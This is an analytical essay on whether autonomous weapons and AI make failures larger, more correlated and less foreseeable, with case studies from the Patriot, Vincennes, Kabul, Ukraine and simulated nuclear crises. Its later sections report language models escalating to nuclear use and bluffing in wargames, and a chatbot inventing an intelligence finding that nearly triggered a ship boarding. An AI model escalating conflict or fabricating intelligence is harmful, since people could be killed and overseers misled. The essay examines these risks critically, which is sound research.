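Wallach had applied the same list to complex systems in general in an earlier conference statement, *Complexity and Governance*, so the list alone does not single out autonomy. The testimony makes a separate claim about autonomy near the end. Greater autonomy, improved intelligence and machine learning can make a system more accurate at particular tasks, but they can also make its overall performance less predictable. If some of that unpredictability consists of huge failures that nobody had thought of, more autonomy means more Black Swans, though the testimony does not state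 this last step.

Black Swans also fit awkwardly into a list of causes. They depend on what an observer expects, so any of the other four causes can produce one. If an unknown programming error shuts down a country's payment system, a design flaw has caused a Black Swan for the banks. The list is still useful because autonomy may affect the causes differently. Replacing a tired operator with a machine may remove some human errors and add some design flaws, but the list doesn't show which effect is larger.

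Wallach also reminded the delegates that risk is often calculated as probability times consequences, so it rises with the power of the weapon. Suppose two weapons each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of attacking the wrong target. If the first would kill ten people and the second 100,000, the expected numbers of deaths are 0.0001 and 1. This is a good reason to worry most about autonomous missiles and submarines with nuclear warheads. But the same calculation applies to weapons under human control, so it does not show that autonomy itself adds risk.

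### Damage potential and flash wars

The defence analyst Paul Scharre explains how autonomy can make failures worse even if it does not make them more common. He defines a system's damage potential as the harm it could do, after it starts to fail, before a person can correct it. This depends on how hazardous the task and its surroundings are, and on how long correction takes. A self-driving car is more hazardous on a crowded street than on a closed track. For a weapon, damage potential also depends on the speed of its attacks, its range and how much ammunition it carries.

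Scharre compares four weapons that attack radars, two of them hypothetical. All four could use the same sensor and targeting software. A fault in that software could make them mistake friendly or civilian objects for enemy radars.

- The HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that an operator has chosen. It has little opportunity to find a wrong target, and the operator can decide not to fire another.
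- The Harpy can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours. It is more likely to come across a wrong target, but it can destroy only one.
- A drone that asks for approval before each attack could also search widely. If one missile went astray, its operator could refuse to approve any more.
- A drone that needs no approval could continue attacking wrong targets until it ran out of missiles, and might stay in the air for 8 to 24 hours.

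Suppose a software fault makes a drone with eight missiles attack a wrong target every ten minutes. If a person must approve each attack and recognises the error after the first, the drone makes one wrong strike. With the same software fault, it makes three if a supervisor takes 25 minutes from the first strike to notice the problem and get a recall order through, and eight if nobody can contact it.

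Scharre adds that a military must consider the damage that all weapons of the same type could do together, because a software flaw in one is probably present in all of them.

Scharre's later article *A Million Mistakes a Second* (Foreign Policy, 2018) applied the idea to whole conflicts. Trading algorithms react faster than people can, and this has produced flash crashes, in which prices collapse within minutes. Regulators responded with circuit breakers, which pause trading in a share when its price moves too quickly. Scharre warns of a "flash war", in which two armies' autonomous weapons react to each other in a similar way, with no regulator to stop them. Rival armies also keep their software secret, so neither can test how their machines would interact.

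The comparison is only partly convincing. War is worse than trading in one respect, because an exchange can cancel mistaken trades but nobody can undo a missile strike. On the other hand, ships and aircraft take minutes or hours to reach their targets, however fast their software runs, and people can use that time to intervene. A flash war is therefore more plausible in cyberspace, or between forces already within firing range of each other.

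### The four premises

Wallach, Scharre and Andrew Ilachinski, the author of the CNA study of military AI, emphasise different parts of the argument. Put together, it has four premises:

1. Autonomous systems are complex adaptive systems.
2. Testing cannot cover all the situations they will meet.
3. People limit failures, because they notice when something is wrong, stop it, and make different mistakes from one another.
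4. Autonomy removes that limit.

### Are autonomous systems complex and adaptive?

Wallach testified without qualification that autonomous systems are best understood as complex adaptive systems. Wallach's *Toward a Ban on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, published a year later in Communications of the ACM, limits the claim to "many if not most" autonomous systems. The narrower claim is more accurate because Holland's definition requires many agents that interact and adapt, and a single Harpy follows fixed rules. A swarm of robots that learn from one another would fit the definition much better.

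Even a crude autonomous machine can fail badly. Wallach imagines loading a four-legged robot with explosives and sending it to a military outpost. While it walks there, the outpost becomes a makeshift hospital. The robot follows its programming and blows up the patients. This happens because circumstances changed and nobody checked again, not because of any emergence or learning.

The first premise is more convincing when it refers to the wider system in which the machines operate, but that system was complex before they arrived. According to an article for the Marine Corps Association, US Marines studied the science of complexity in the 1990s and concluded that military forces were complex adaptive systems. The system's complexity therefore cannot by itself show that autonomy makes it more dangerous. Autonomous weapons may make the system faster and its parts more alike, but those effects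 belong to the other premises.

### What can testing cover?

Ilachinski gives four reasons why autonomous systems are hard to test. They have too many possible internal states to check. Their behaviour depends on their surroundings, which multiplies the number of cases. To the extent that they are complex adaptive systems, they will sometimes do something new. Finally, their operators need to trust them, and testers cannot measure that trust by running a scripted test on the machine alone.

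The number of cases grows very quickly. If 30 conditions can each be present or absent, there are about 1.07 billion combinations. At one test per second, checking them all would take 34 years. With 40 conditions, it would take nearly 35,000 years.

Changes to a machine make testing even harder. Wallach notes that correcting an error or adding a feature can alter how a system behaves, so testers have to start again. A machine that learns in the field changes without anyone updating it. Ilachinski concludes that such machines would need periodic recertification, at intervals that depend on what they have experienced. The Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons required testers to analyse "unanticipated emergent behavior" and to consider enemies who adapt. Ilachinski found in 2017 that the existing test procedures made no provision for either.

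Scharre reports that ordinary software averages 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code across the industry, and that rigorous testing has sometimes reduced this to 0.1 to 0.5. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines, so even at those low rates it would contain 2,000 to 10,000 errors. NASA reduced the known errors in the space shuttle's software to zero, but that program had only about 500,000 lines and took teams of engineers an enormous amount of work.

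Even ordinary situations can go untested. When eight F-22 fighters crossed the International Date Line on their first deployment to the Pacific, all their onboard computer systems shut down, and the US Air Force nearly lost the aircraft. Everyone involved knew about the date line, but the tests had not shown how the software would react to it. All eight aircraft failed together because they had the same fault.

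These examples support the second premise, but its importance is easy to exaggerate. Nobody tests every possible state of an airliner, yet airliners are very safe. Testers can estimate how often a machine fails by sampling the conditions in which people will use it. Wallach was therefore too pessimistic when he testified that only exhaustive testing could show whether a system would behave in an uncertain manner. The Communications of the ACM article accepts that engineers have used formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, for some complex systems, but doubts that existing methods would work for machines that learn or plan in complicated social settings. A proof also covers only what the specification mentions, so proving that a drone will stay inside a marked area would not guarantee that the area still contains no hospital.

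Scharre argues that a complex machine may be predictable and safe in most conditions, but its operators can't be sure where those conditions end. Sampling can show that ordinary failures are rare, but it provides much less evidence about situations nobody thought to include, which are the ones that matter for Black Swans.

Nobody can test people exhaustively either, but people have long experience of how other people fail. A sergeant knows that a tired sentry may mistake a shadow for an intruder. Software can make mistakes that a supervisor would not know to watch for. Scharre cites an experiment in which image-recognition software identified patterns that looked like static as animals or other objects, with more than 99.6 per cent confidence.

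### How people limit failures

Scharre's best example of noticing and stopping comes from the war in Kosovo. On 17 April 1999, two American aircraft set out to destroy a mobile radar in Serbia. One of them launched a weapon that a crew member steered using a camera in its nose. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture became clear enough to show what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the crew member steered the weapon into an empty field. A review of the recording found a church but no positively identifiable radar.

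The crew could do this because they understood what they saw and had a control that worked. Without that understanding, intervention can do harm. Wallach gives the example of a Global Hawk, an uncrewed American surveillance aircraft, which landed safely on 6 December 1999 but veered off the runway in the confusion that followed. Its nose collapsed, causing $5.3 million of damage. Engineers often respond to accidents like this by making the machine more autonomous. Wallach argues that operators find a more sophisticated machine harder to predict, so they may be less able to help the next time something goes wrong.

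People also limit failures because they make different mistakes from one another. Scharre thinks it extremely unlikely that thousands of soldiers would make the same mistake, whereas thousands of identical machines easily could.

Human diversity has limits, however. Knight and Leveson tested a method in which several programmers write the same program separately to avoid making the same errors. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts that the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if the errors had been independent. People with similar training had made similar mistakes on the same difficult parts. Among 1,000 units, even a correlation of 0.01 between failures makes the variance of the number of failures about 11 times as large as it would be if the units failed independently.

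An army or company can make its machines less alike by buying from several suppliers, but the number of suppliers can overstate how diverse the machines are. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the Knight and Leveson experiment with 48 programs written by coding agents that used 23 AI models, and *Builder, Defender, Breaker* reports that they found substantial common-mode failure. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites research in which models from different companies chose the same wrong answers more often than chance would explain.

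Neither the human nor the machine results come from combat. They support a modest version of the third premise, which is that people's mistakes are usually less alike than identical machines' mistakes, and that people can sometimes stop a failure if they understand it in time.

### Does autonomy remove the limit?

Having a person in the loop does not guarantee safety. An American Patriot missile battery had one when it shot down a British aircraft in 2003. Removing the person does not always make the potential damage unlimited either, since a Harpy operating without a person in the loop can still destroy only one target, however badly its software fails.

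Automation can also add safeguards. The American C-RAM system shoots down rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds aimed at military bases. It automatically creates no-fire zones around friendly aircraft, and Scharre thinks it tracks those aircraft more precisely than people could. A human operator still checks each target before the system fires. The automatic zones and the human check have different weaknesses, so together they protect better than either would alone.

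AI agents can check each other's work, but they may miss many errors. In a team of agents, one may plan a task, another carry it out and a third criticise the result. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an experiment by Barrak with a team like this. A flawed initial plan was the best single predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors. The result suggests that making individual agents more reliable would help, because they would pass on fewer errors. But agents built on the same model may miss the same errors, and would then be a poor substitute for a person who thinks differently.

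People can also lose control without formally handing it to machines. Price, Walker and Wiley (2018), three American officers writing in the military journal *PRISM*, imagined a flash war in 2024 that ends with the United States and China exchanging nuclear strikes in the Pacific, even though neither side has deployed fully autonomous weapons. The story is not evidence, but it illustrates how a leader could formally make every decision and still be unable to stop an escalation if computers supply the information and events move too fast for anyone to question it.

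Autonomy can also have the opposite effect. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, points out that software that recognises a missile launch sooner would give leaders more time to think. The fourth premise, that autonomy removes the human limit, is therefore true only when machines act faster than people can understand and stop them, and no other safeguard or physical limit takes its place.

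### A fleet that is safer on average

Suppose an organisation uses the same 1,000 machines on every mission. Each machine has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making a serious error on a mission, and the errors are independent. The organisation then replaces these machines with better ones that all run the same software. The new machines make no errors individually, but in 1 mission out of 10,000 a shared fault makes them all err at once.

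| | Old fleet, independent errors | New fleet, one shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average errors per mission | 1 | 0.1 |
| Missions with at least one error | 63 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Missions with ten or more errors | 1 in 9 million | 1 in 10,000 |
| Average errors in a mission that has any | 1.6 | 1,000 |

The new fleet makes a tenth as many errors, but ten or more of its machines err at once about 900 times as often. Which fleet is safer depends on how harm grows with the number of simultaneous errors. If each error does the same damage whatever the other machines do, the new fleet causes a tenth as much harm. But suppose harm grows with the square of the number of simultaneous errors, because hospitals and rescue services cannot cope with many at once. Average harm is then about 2 units per mission for the old fleet and 1,000²/10,000, or 100 units, for the new one.

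A supervisor could reverse this result. If the machines act one after another and someone halts the new fleet after 20 errors, average harm falls to 20²/10,000, or 0.04 units, which makes the new fleet much safer than the old one by either measure. But the supervisor makes no difference if all 1,000 machines act within the same second.

The example also shows that "autonomy makes failures worse" can mean four different things.

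None of the four premises implies that autonomous machines fail more often than the people or machines they replace. The new fleet has far fewer missions with errors.

More autonomy could make failures **larger**. When the new fleet fails, the failure is repeated 1,000 times. A failure can also be large when it involves only one machine, such as a submarine with nuclear missiles. Scharre's account of damage potential supports this claim wherever nobody can intervene in time.

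The new fleet's failures are larger because they are more correlated. Correlated failures can still be foreseeable. An operator may know that a solar storm would ground every drone that relies on satellite navigation, and plan for it.

On this argument, greater autonomy makes failures less foreseeable. The old fleet makes errors in most missions, so its operators learn what goes wrong. The new fleet has a 90 per cent chance of completing 1,000 missions without an error, so its operators could easily conclude that it never fails. The difficulty of testing also makes failures harder to foresee.

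A Black Swan is both large and unexpected, so the argument depends on the claims that autonomy makes failures larger and harder to foresee. It does not depend on failures becoming more frequent, so the accident rates of autonomous machines can neither prove nor refute it.

An organisation that compares machines one at a time can have good reason to choose the new fleet, because it will see the tenfold improvement but miss the shared fault. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises a 2021 result by Kleinberg and Raghavan, who showed that a shared rule can look best to each decision-maker separately and still leave society worse off because its failures are correlated.

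*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) reports that when AI models traded on misleading information in a simulated financial market, market errors were five to seven times as large as with random noise alone, because the models failed together. Two highly capable models from different companies failed in more similar ways than two weaker models from the same company. It is not yet known whether this happens outside simulated markets, or how it changes as the number of traders grows.

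A shared fault can also come from a supplier. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of insurance for AI agents, warns that a flaw at one of the three companies that supply 80 per cent of the foundation model market could spread quickly to the products built on that company's models. It adds that each company maintains several model families, which do not all fail in the same way.

### Can an unforeseeable event become more likely?

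The argument may seem confused, because if nobody has thought of an event, nobody has given it a probability that could go up.

It is possible to know what makes a disaster more likely without knowing its probability or forecasting the particular event. Suppose every mission has some unknown chance p of a disaster that nobody has imagined. If missions are independent, the chance of at least one disaster in n missions is 1 − (1 − p)^n. This increases with n for every value of p between 0 and 1, so an organisation that doubles its number of missions increases its exposure. It can also become more fragile, for instance by connecting systems that used to be separate.

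*Agile, Antifragile, Artificial–Intelligence–Enabled Command and Control* (Simpson, El Sawah and colleagues, 2021) applies this reasoning to software that helps commanders direct a war, and warns of a "fragility trap". Software trained on past or simulated wars may respond very quickly to similar events, but an enemy will try to do something the training data does not contain. The software may then misclassify the new situation as a familiar one and continue to recommend decisions at high speed. An army becomes more exposed to this error as it delegates more decisions that require context and judgement.

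They ask whether an army should let a machine decide to use deadly force when it is 99 per cent confident. If that confidence is accurate and the decisions are independent, the chance of at least one error in 100 decisions is 63 per cent. Their answer depends on how much harm waiting would do. They would consider letting AI fully control the defence against a salvo of hypersonic missiles, because doing nothing would be disastrous, but they want human judgement in a decision to launch such an attack. Their argument is theoretical, and they do not measure whether armies with more AI are more fragile.

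The reply about exposure also has a gap, because it holds p constant when autonomy might reduce it. If machines carried out twice as many missions with a third of the risk in each, the total risk would fall by about a third. Because p is unknown, nobody can check beforehand whether this would happen. The reply therefore supports the claim that an organisation has become more exposed or more fragile, but not the stronger claim that a Black Swan has become more likely overall.

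Before they deploy a system, engineers usually list the ways they expect it to fail. After each serious accident, investigators could check whether the cause was on the list. If a larger share of accidents in more autonomous systems had unlisted causes, after allowing for how new the systems were and how carefully engineers had compiled the lists, this would be direct evidence that those systems' failures are less foreseeable.

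### The disasters that people cause

Leaving decisions to people is also risky. Horowitz notes that tired, angry or undertrained soldiers make mistakes that kill people, and that replacing some of their decisions with algorithms might help. People also commit atrocities on purpose. Wallach accepts that it may be possible to show that autonomous vehicles cause far fewer deaths than human drivers, although comparable figures for combat will be hard to collect.

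Human errors can be correlated as well, especially in a hierarchy. In 1854, a misunderstood order sent more than 600 British cavalrymen charging into Russian artillery at Balaclava. They obeyed it even though, as Scharre argues, people can refuse orders that make no sense, such as an order to attack their own side, or recognise that a set of target coordinates is their own base.

This objection shows that removing people need not increase the number of disasters. The worst disasters could still become larger or harder to foresee, because the average can fall while the extreme gets worse, as in the fleet example. Finding out whether they would requires comparing the rare catastrophes of both kinds of system, which is difficult because there are centuries of records of human error in war but very few records of autonomous weapons.

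Horowitz reaches a similar conclusion about nuclear weapons. Militaries have strong reasons not to automate carelessly, because they want systems that work and like to keep control of their most destructive weapons. But Horowitz expects people to overestimate new technologies at first, and later they may trust them too little. There is not yet enough evidence to say whether AI will make nuclear war more or less likely. If Horowitz is right about the early period, Black Swans are most likely then, because a failure surprises people most when they have overestimated the technology.

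### The case for local autonomy

The complexity scientist Yaneer Bar-Yam offers a reason to expect that less central control can make a system safer. His argument starts from the law of requisite variety, which the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby published in 1956. Under this law, a system needs at least as many different responses as there are disturbances that require different responses. If an organisation faces four kinds of emergency and has procedures for three, the fourth will eventually harm it.

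*Multiscale variety in complex systems* (Bar-Yam, 2004) extended the law to account for scale, the number of parts that must act together. Lifting a piano requires several people to do the same thing at the same time, while searching a town requires them to do different things in different places. These abilities trade off because parts that move together cannot also act separately.

A group of 12 robots shows how this works. Suppose each robot can choose among four actions, which amounts to two bits of information.

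| Organisation | Possible combinations | Variety in bits | Robots acting together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each robot decides for itself | 4¹² = 16,777,216 | 24 | 1 |
| Three teams of four | 4³ = 64 | 6 | 4 |
| One commander for all | 4 | 2 | 12 |

Multiplying the last two columns gives 24 in every row. *The Inherent Instability of Disordered Systems (2018)* states that, in general, the total depends only on the number of parts and the variety of each. Reorganising the robots can move variety from one scale to another but cannot increase the total. A commander who gains the power to move all 12 robots at once therefore gives up almost all their ability to respond to local differences.

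Norman and Bar-Yam (2016), in *Special Operations Forces*, use this trade-off to argue that small military teams should make many decisions without consulting headquarters. Details disappear as information travels up a hierarchy, and a team in a village may need those details. They compare such teams to the immune system, whose cells find and attack infections locally without waiting for instructions from the brain, and conventional forces to muscles, which have to act together. They also think that local action can deal with a small disturbance before it leads to a cascade of crises.

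If they are right, local autonomy can reduce the risk of very large failures. Units that do not depend on one another or on a single headquarters are less likely to fail together. Wallach's *Complexity and Governance* recommends separating subsystems through modular design as one way to prevent some disasters.

But Norman and Bar-Yam are writing about people free from central command, not machines free from human direction. The teams they describe need advanced training, knowledge of the local culture and a long-term presence that earns trust. A thousand robots with the same software may each respond to local conditions and still share a fault. They normally behave like the robots in the first row of the table, but when the fault appears they all do the same thing, like those in the last row, although no commander has chosen it. To get the protection Bar-Yam describes, their operator would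 need robots that differ in how they can fail as well as in what they do.

Decentralisation also makes large threats harder to handle. Bar-Yam's version of the law requires a system to match its environment at every scale, so an organisation that faces large threats needs some way to act as a whole. A fault shared by 1,000 robots is one such threat. Local teams could switch off the robots near them, but stopping the entire fleet in time would require somebody with the authority and means to halt all of it at once.

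## Evidence from military systems

Since the 1980s, armed forces have used weapons that can identify and attack targets automatically. Accidents and near misses involving these weapons provide some evidence about how automated systems fail in practice and how well people catch the errors.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is an American air defence system that shoots down missiles and aircraft. Its software uses features such as speed and flight path to classify the objects its radar detects. The system also sends a radio query called identification friend or foe (IFF), which friendly aircraft should answer automatically with a code. Depending on the mode, the system either waits for its crew to approve an attack or fires unless they stop it. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) counts three friendly-fire incidents among the Patriot's 12 engagements in the 2003 Iraq War.

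On 23 March, a Patriot battery in Kuwait detected a British Tornado returning from a mission. The software classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and therefore as a threat to the battery. A British inquiry found that the criteria for this category were very broad, covering missiles from all over the world and not just those Iraq might have. The Tornado did not answer the IFF query, probably because its equipment had failed, and the battery lacked the codes for a second type of query.

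The battery's data links were still on their way from the United States, so the crew could not easily compare what they saw with other units. They had about a minute to decide, and they had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. They fired, killing both men in the Tornado. The inquiry thought the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft if the crew had waited.

Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot destroyed the battery with a missile, but nobody was hurt.

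After the loss of the Tornado, commanders had ordered Patriot crews to keep their launchers on standby so that the system could not fire by itself. On 2 April, a battery reported an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. Several Patriot radars close together had followed the same aircraft, and their pulses produced a false trajectory, or "ghost track". An officer ordered the launchers to be made ready in case the battery needed them. But the system was still in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready. It hit a nearby US Navy F/A-18C and killed the pilot.

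The loss of the Tornado was not a Black Swan for the US Army. The IFF system had performed poorly in training exercises, and pilots were afraid to fly near Patriot batteries because the radars often locked on to their aircraft. Testers had also found that the software could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles. The Army neither corrected this fault nor taught operators about it, so for the Patriot crew it was one of Aven's unknown knowns. In 2005, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, wrote that it "remains puzzled" that nobody had fixed the IFF problem properly.

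The ghost track was more plausibly unforeseen, and Ding thinks developers would have had difficulty discovering it. The standby order then interacted with the automatic mode in a way that the people who gave the order had not intended, which fits Perrow's idea of a normal accident. But by April it was already known that a Patriot could shoot down a friendly aircraft, and losing one aircraft is not an extreme event in a war.

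Scharre calls a person who must approve each attack a natural fail-safe. The Patriot crew who shot down the Tornado were in that position, but almost everything they knew about the target came from the system they were supposed to check. The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control. Ding doubts that this would have helped much, because even experienced operators would have had too little time and information to overrule the system's classification of the target.

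### Acquisition and software development

Normal accident theory and high-reliability theory both focus on what happens after an organisation starts using a system. Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that many accidents originate years earlier, when contractors design the software. American military contractors have typically followed a "waterfall" process, in which they settle the requirements, then design, build and test the product in sequence. Operators usually try the product only near the end, when major changes are expensive.

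This can leave operators with confusing displays and hide faults that appear only when people use a system in ways its designers did not expect. Ding's example is the Patriot battery that failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, in 1991. The missile killed 28 American soldiers.

The Patriot's computer counted time in tenths of a second, but it stored each tenth with a rounding error of about 0.000000095 seconds. After 100 hours of continuous operation, it had counted 3.6 million tenths, and its clock was off by about a third of a second. A Scud travels more than 500 metres in that time, so the radar searched for it in the wrong place. Restarting the computer would have cleared the error. Specialists knew about the problem and had written a correction, but did not treat it as urgent because they did not expect crews to leave the computer running for so long.

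Ding tests the theory on four cases: the Patriot shootdowns, the destruction of an Iranian airliner by the USS *Vincennes* in 1988, the collision of the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* in 2017 and the evacuation of Kabul in 2021. Ding uses process tracing, following the decisions that led to each outcome and checking which theory's predictions they match. The evidence comes from declassified documents, archived discussions among computer specialists and interviews with people who had built or tested the systems. To make the test harder, Ding chose accidents that other scholars had attributed to complexity or poor training.

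The *McCain* turned suddenly into the path of an oil tanker near Singapore, and ten of its sailors died. The ship's navigation system was in a backup mode that let several stations take over the steering, and the crew lost track of which station controlled which propeller. Sailors had regularly disabled the touch screen to avoid changing course by accident. The navy initially blamed the crew, but it had modernised the system without consulting its own experts on how people use equipment.

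During the Kabul airlift, which carried more than 120,000 people, the US Air Force scheduled flights with software from Kessel Run, its own development unit. Kessel Run worked in short cycles and continually asked users for feedback. When the software began to fail because it could not handle so many flights, programmers fixed it within 12 hours with help from staff at the air operations centre.

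The Kabul case is weak support for the theory because it was a single mission, and a scheduling error was much less likely to kill anyone than an error by an air defence system. All four cases are also American. More seriously, the waterfall process was so common that many systems with good safety records must have used it too. The study leaves those systems out, so it cannot show how much the process raises the risk of an accident.

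Complexity alone, however, does not fully explain these cases. It may explain why the ghost track surprised people, but not why the army left a known IFF fault unrepaired for years. Developers also add some complexity by choice. The *McCain*'s designers, for example, added the option to transfer control of each propeller separately. Two equally complex weapons may therefore carry different risks if one developer listens to operators and repairs faults sooner.

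This also applies to autonomous weapons, although each update requires new testing, as Wallach pointed out. Ding accepts that continual updating may be unsuitable where the stakes are highest, as in nuclear command and control.

### Two cases of people overruling a machine

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, followed by four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty at a command centre near Moscow, had only minutes to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He reported it as a false alarm because he expected a surprise attack to involve hundreds of missiles, he distrusted the new system, and ground radars had detected nothing. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for missile launches.

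A simple calculation supports Petrov's scepticism. Suppose a warning system never misses an attack but gives one false alarm a year, and the chance of a real attack in any year is 1 in 1,000. There would then be about 1,000 false alarms for every real attack. A machine that retaliated automatically would almost certainly start a war by mistake.

It is less certain that Petrov prevented a nuclear war. He had no authority to launch missiles, and his superiors might also have rejected the warning after checking the radars. His decision also didn't come from a reliable procedure. Petrov later put the chance that the attack was real at about 50 per cent, and he thought that colleagues with a purely military education might have passed the warning on.

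On 3 July 1988, the crew of the USS *Vincennes* wrongly disbelieved their equipment. The American cruiser was confronting Iranian speedboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off nearby. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly showed that the airliner was climbing, but crew members reported a fighter descending towards them. The captain decided to fire about four minutes after the aircraft appeared on radar, and two missiles killed all 290 people on board.

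Investigators attributed the mistake mainly to stress and to "scenario fulfilment", the tendency to ignore evidence that conflicts with an expected scenario. Petrov also interpreted his data in light of an expectation, but his happened to be right, and he had a second set of sensors to check against the first. Human judgement can therefore introduce errors as well as remove them.

Ding argues that the design of Aegis made the crew's mistake more likely. The display showed the aircraft's altitude but not whether it was rising or falling, so operators had to compare readings taken at different times. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA who had served on ships with similar equipment, had argued for an indicator that would have shown this directly.

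The computer may also have changed the airliner's track number and given the old one to a US Navy aircraft that was landing on a carrier. Crew members who asked about the old number would then have received accurate information about the wrong aircraft. They may instead have misread the airliner's shrinking distance as its altitude. The official investigation's 153-page report mentions the captain more than 70 times but never mentions RCA.

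Hindsight could have influenced these criticisms, but one predates the accident. Government auditors who finished their interviews in March 1988 found that the navy's tests of Aegis were unrealistic. Crews could often guess when and from which direction a simulated attack would come.

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Researchers cannot experiment with real nuclear crises, so some have put language models, the type of AI behind chatbots, in charge of imaginary countries. In *AI Arms and Influence*, a King's College London study, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

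On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action. The action could differ from the announcement, so the models could bluff. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The more aggressive side usually gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Nuclear actions had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of accidentally becoming more severe, and the opponent could not tell that this was an accident.

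The study reports that both sides engaged in nuclear signalling, which includes alerts and demonstrations but not attacks, in 95 per cent of games. It also reports that at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are intended for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of games. All-out nuclear war occurred only three times. Gemini chose it once, and the accident rule produced the other two after GPT-5.2 had chosen less extreme nuclear actions. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

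These percentages are not estimates of how often AI would escalate a real crisis. The rules rewarded aggression, and using nuclear weapons had no consequences outside the game, whereas a real leader could lose whole cities. The prompts described one leader as unpredictable and willing to take risks, and some scenarios suggested that an opportunity might never return. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few to establish all the findings with confidence, and adds that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions.

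The study also had no human players, so it cannot show whether people would have been more restrained under the same rules. Payne cites a 2024 experiment by Max Lamparth and colleagues that compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive, and their choices depended strongly on how the researchers described the scenario.

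GPT-5.2 escalated much further when the game had a deadline. Its median peak on Payne's scale was 175 in open-ended games and 900 in games with a deadline. On that scale, nuclear signalling starts at 125, tactical nuclear use starts at 450, and all-out nuclear war is 1,000. A tester who had used only open-ended games would have considered the model cautious. The deadline games also had different storylines, so the deadline may not explain the entire difference. Even so, this is the most useful result for the argument about autonomy because it illustrates how a machine can pass many tests and behave very differently in a situation they did not include.

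### The false report about a Chinese ship

Language models have already influenced real military operations. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), a CNN investigation published in September, describes an incident that spring, during the war with Iran. American forces prepared to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East after an intelligence report claimed it was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme.

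The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* summarises how the error spread. An analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo. The chatbot combined classified and public information and invented the conclusion about nuclear components. The analyst did not notice the error, used AI again to put the finding into the standard format and sent it up the chain of command. Aircraft were airborne and boarding teams were preparing when officials examined the report more closely and called off the operation.

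CNN relied on four anonymous sources, and the Pentagon did not respond to its questions. According to The Times of Israel's *US nearly raided Chinese ship after AI falsely flagged ‘nuclear’ cargo*, CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. One source said the report "almost started a war", but that is a judgement about what China would have done if Americans had boarded the ship.

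The chatbot had very little autonomy, since it could not send aircraft and people made every decision. But a report that many people have handled can seem more carefully checked than it is. Suppose four officials each have a 20 per cent chance of missing an error. The chance that all four miss it is 1 in 625 if they check independently, but 1 in 5 if the last three trust the first. A standard format can encourage such trust by making a chatbot's guess look like an ordinary intelligence report.

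People eventually stopped the operation, and they had time to because intercepting a ship takes much longer than launching a missile. The error was foreseeable, since chatbots are well known for inventing facts and CNN's sources said comparable mistakes had happened before. The sources also said the armed services had no common rules for catching AI errors when selecting targets.

### Autonomous drones in Ukraine

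Electronic jamming has encouraged both sides in the war in Ukraine to give drones more autonomy, because a drone that depends on a radio link may crash when it loses the signal. In the most common solution, a person still chooses the target. VTC News' *Ukraine nâng cấp UAV AI, tự khoá mục tiêu* describes an attack on a warehouse where Russian drone operators were sheltering. After two ordinary drones failed because of jamming, the crew of a third drone, a Bumblebee, selected the building and switched control to the software. The drone lost contact near the ground but still hit the warehouse wall.

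On 6 July 2026, a Russian Molniya drone killed three civilians near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* summarises a New York Times investigation of the attack. Russian operators had sent the drone to the petrol station, but its software chose the exact target during the last part of the flight. Investigators found no antenna for remote control, but they found unencrypted code that listed the types of object the software could recognise and attack, such as propane tanks.

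Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, called this the first documented case of a Russian drone with autonomous targeting killing civilians. Much of the evidence comes from officials in Ukraine, which is a party to the war, but the chipmaker Nvidia confirmed that photographs of the wreckage showed one of its small computers.

The drone failed to clear an apartment building on its way to the petrol station and exploded near people sheltering below, so the deaths are not evidence that the software identified the wrong target. A human pilot could have made the same mistake, and an attack on a petrol station in a city endangers civilians even if it goes as planned. But nobody could call the drone back once it was on its final approach.

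Ukraine has used similar technology. Mykhailo Fedorov, its former defence minister, said that Ukrainian drones had killed Russian soldiers in autonomous mode as early as 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. The defenders of Zaporizhzhia have also started putting plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition. Such adaptations make earlier tests less informative, because software that recognised a propane tank in testing may attack something else once the tank is disguised.

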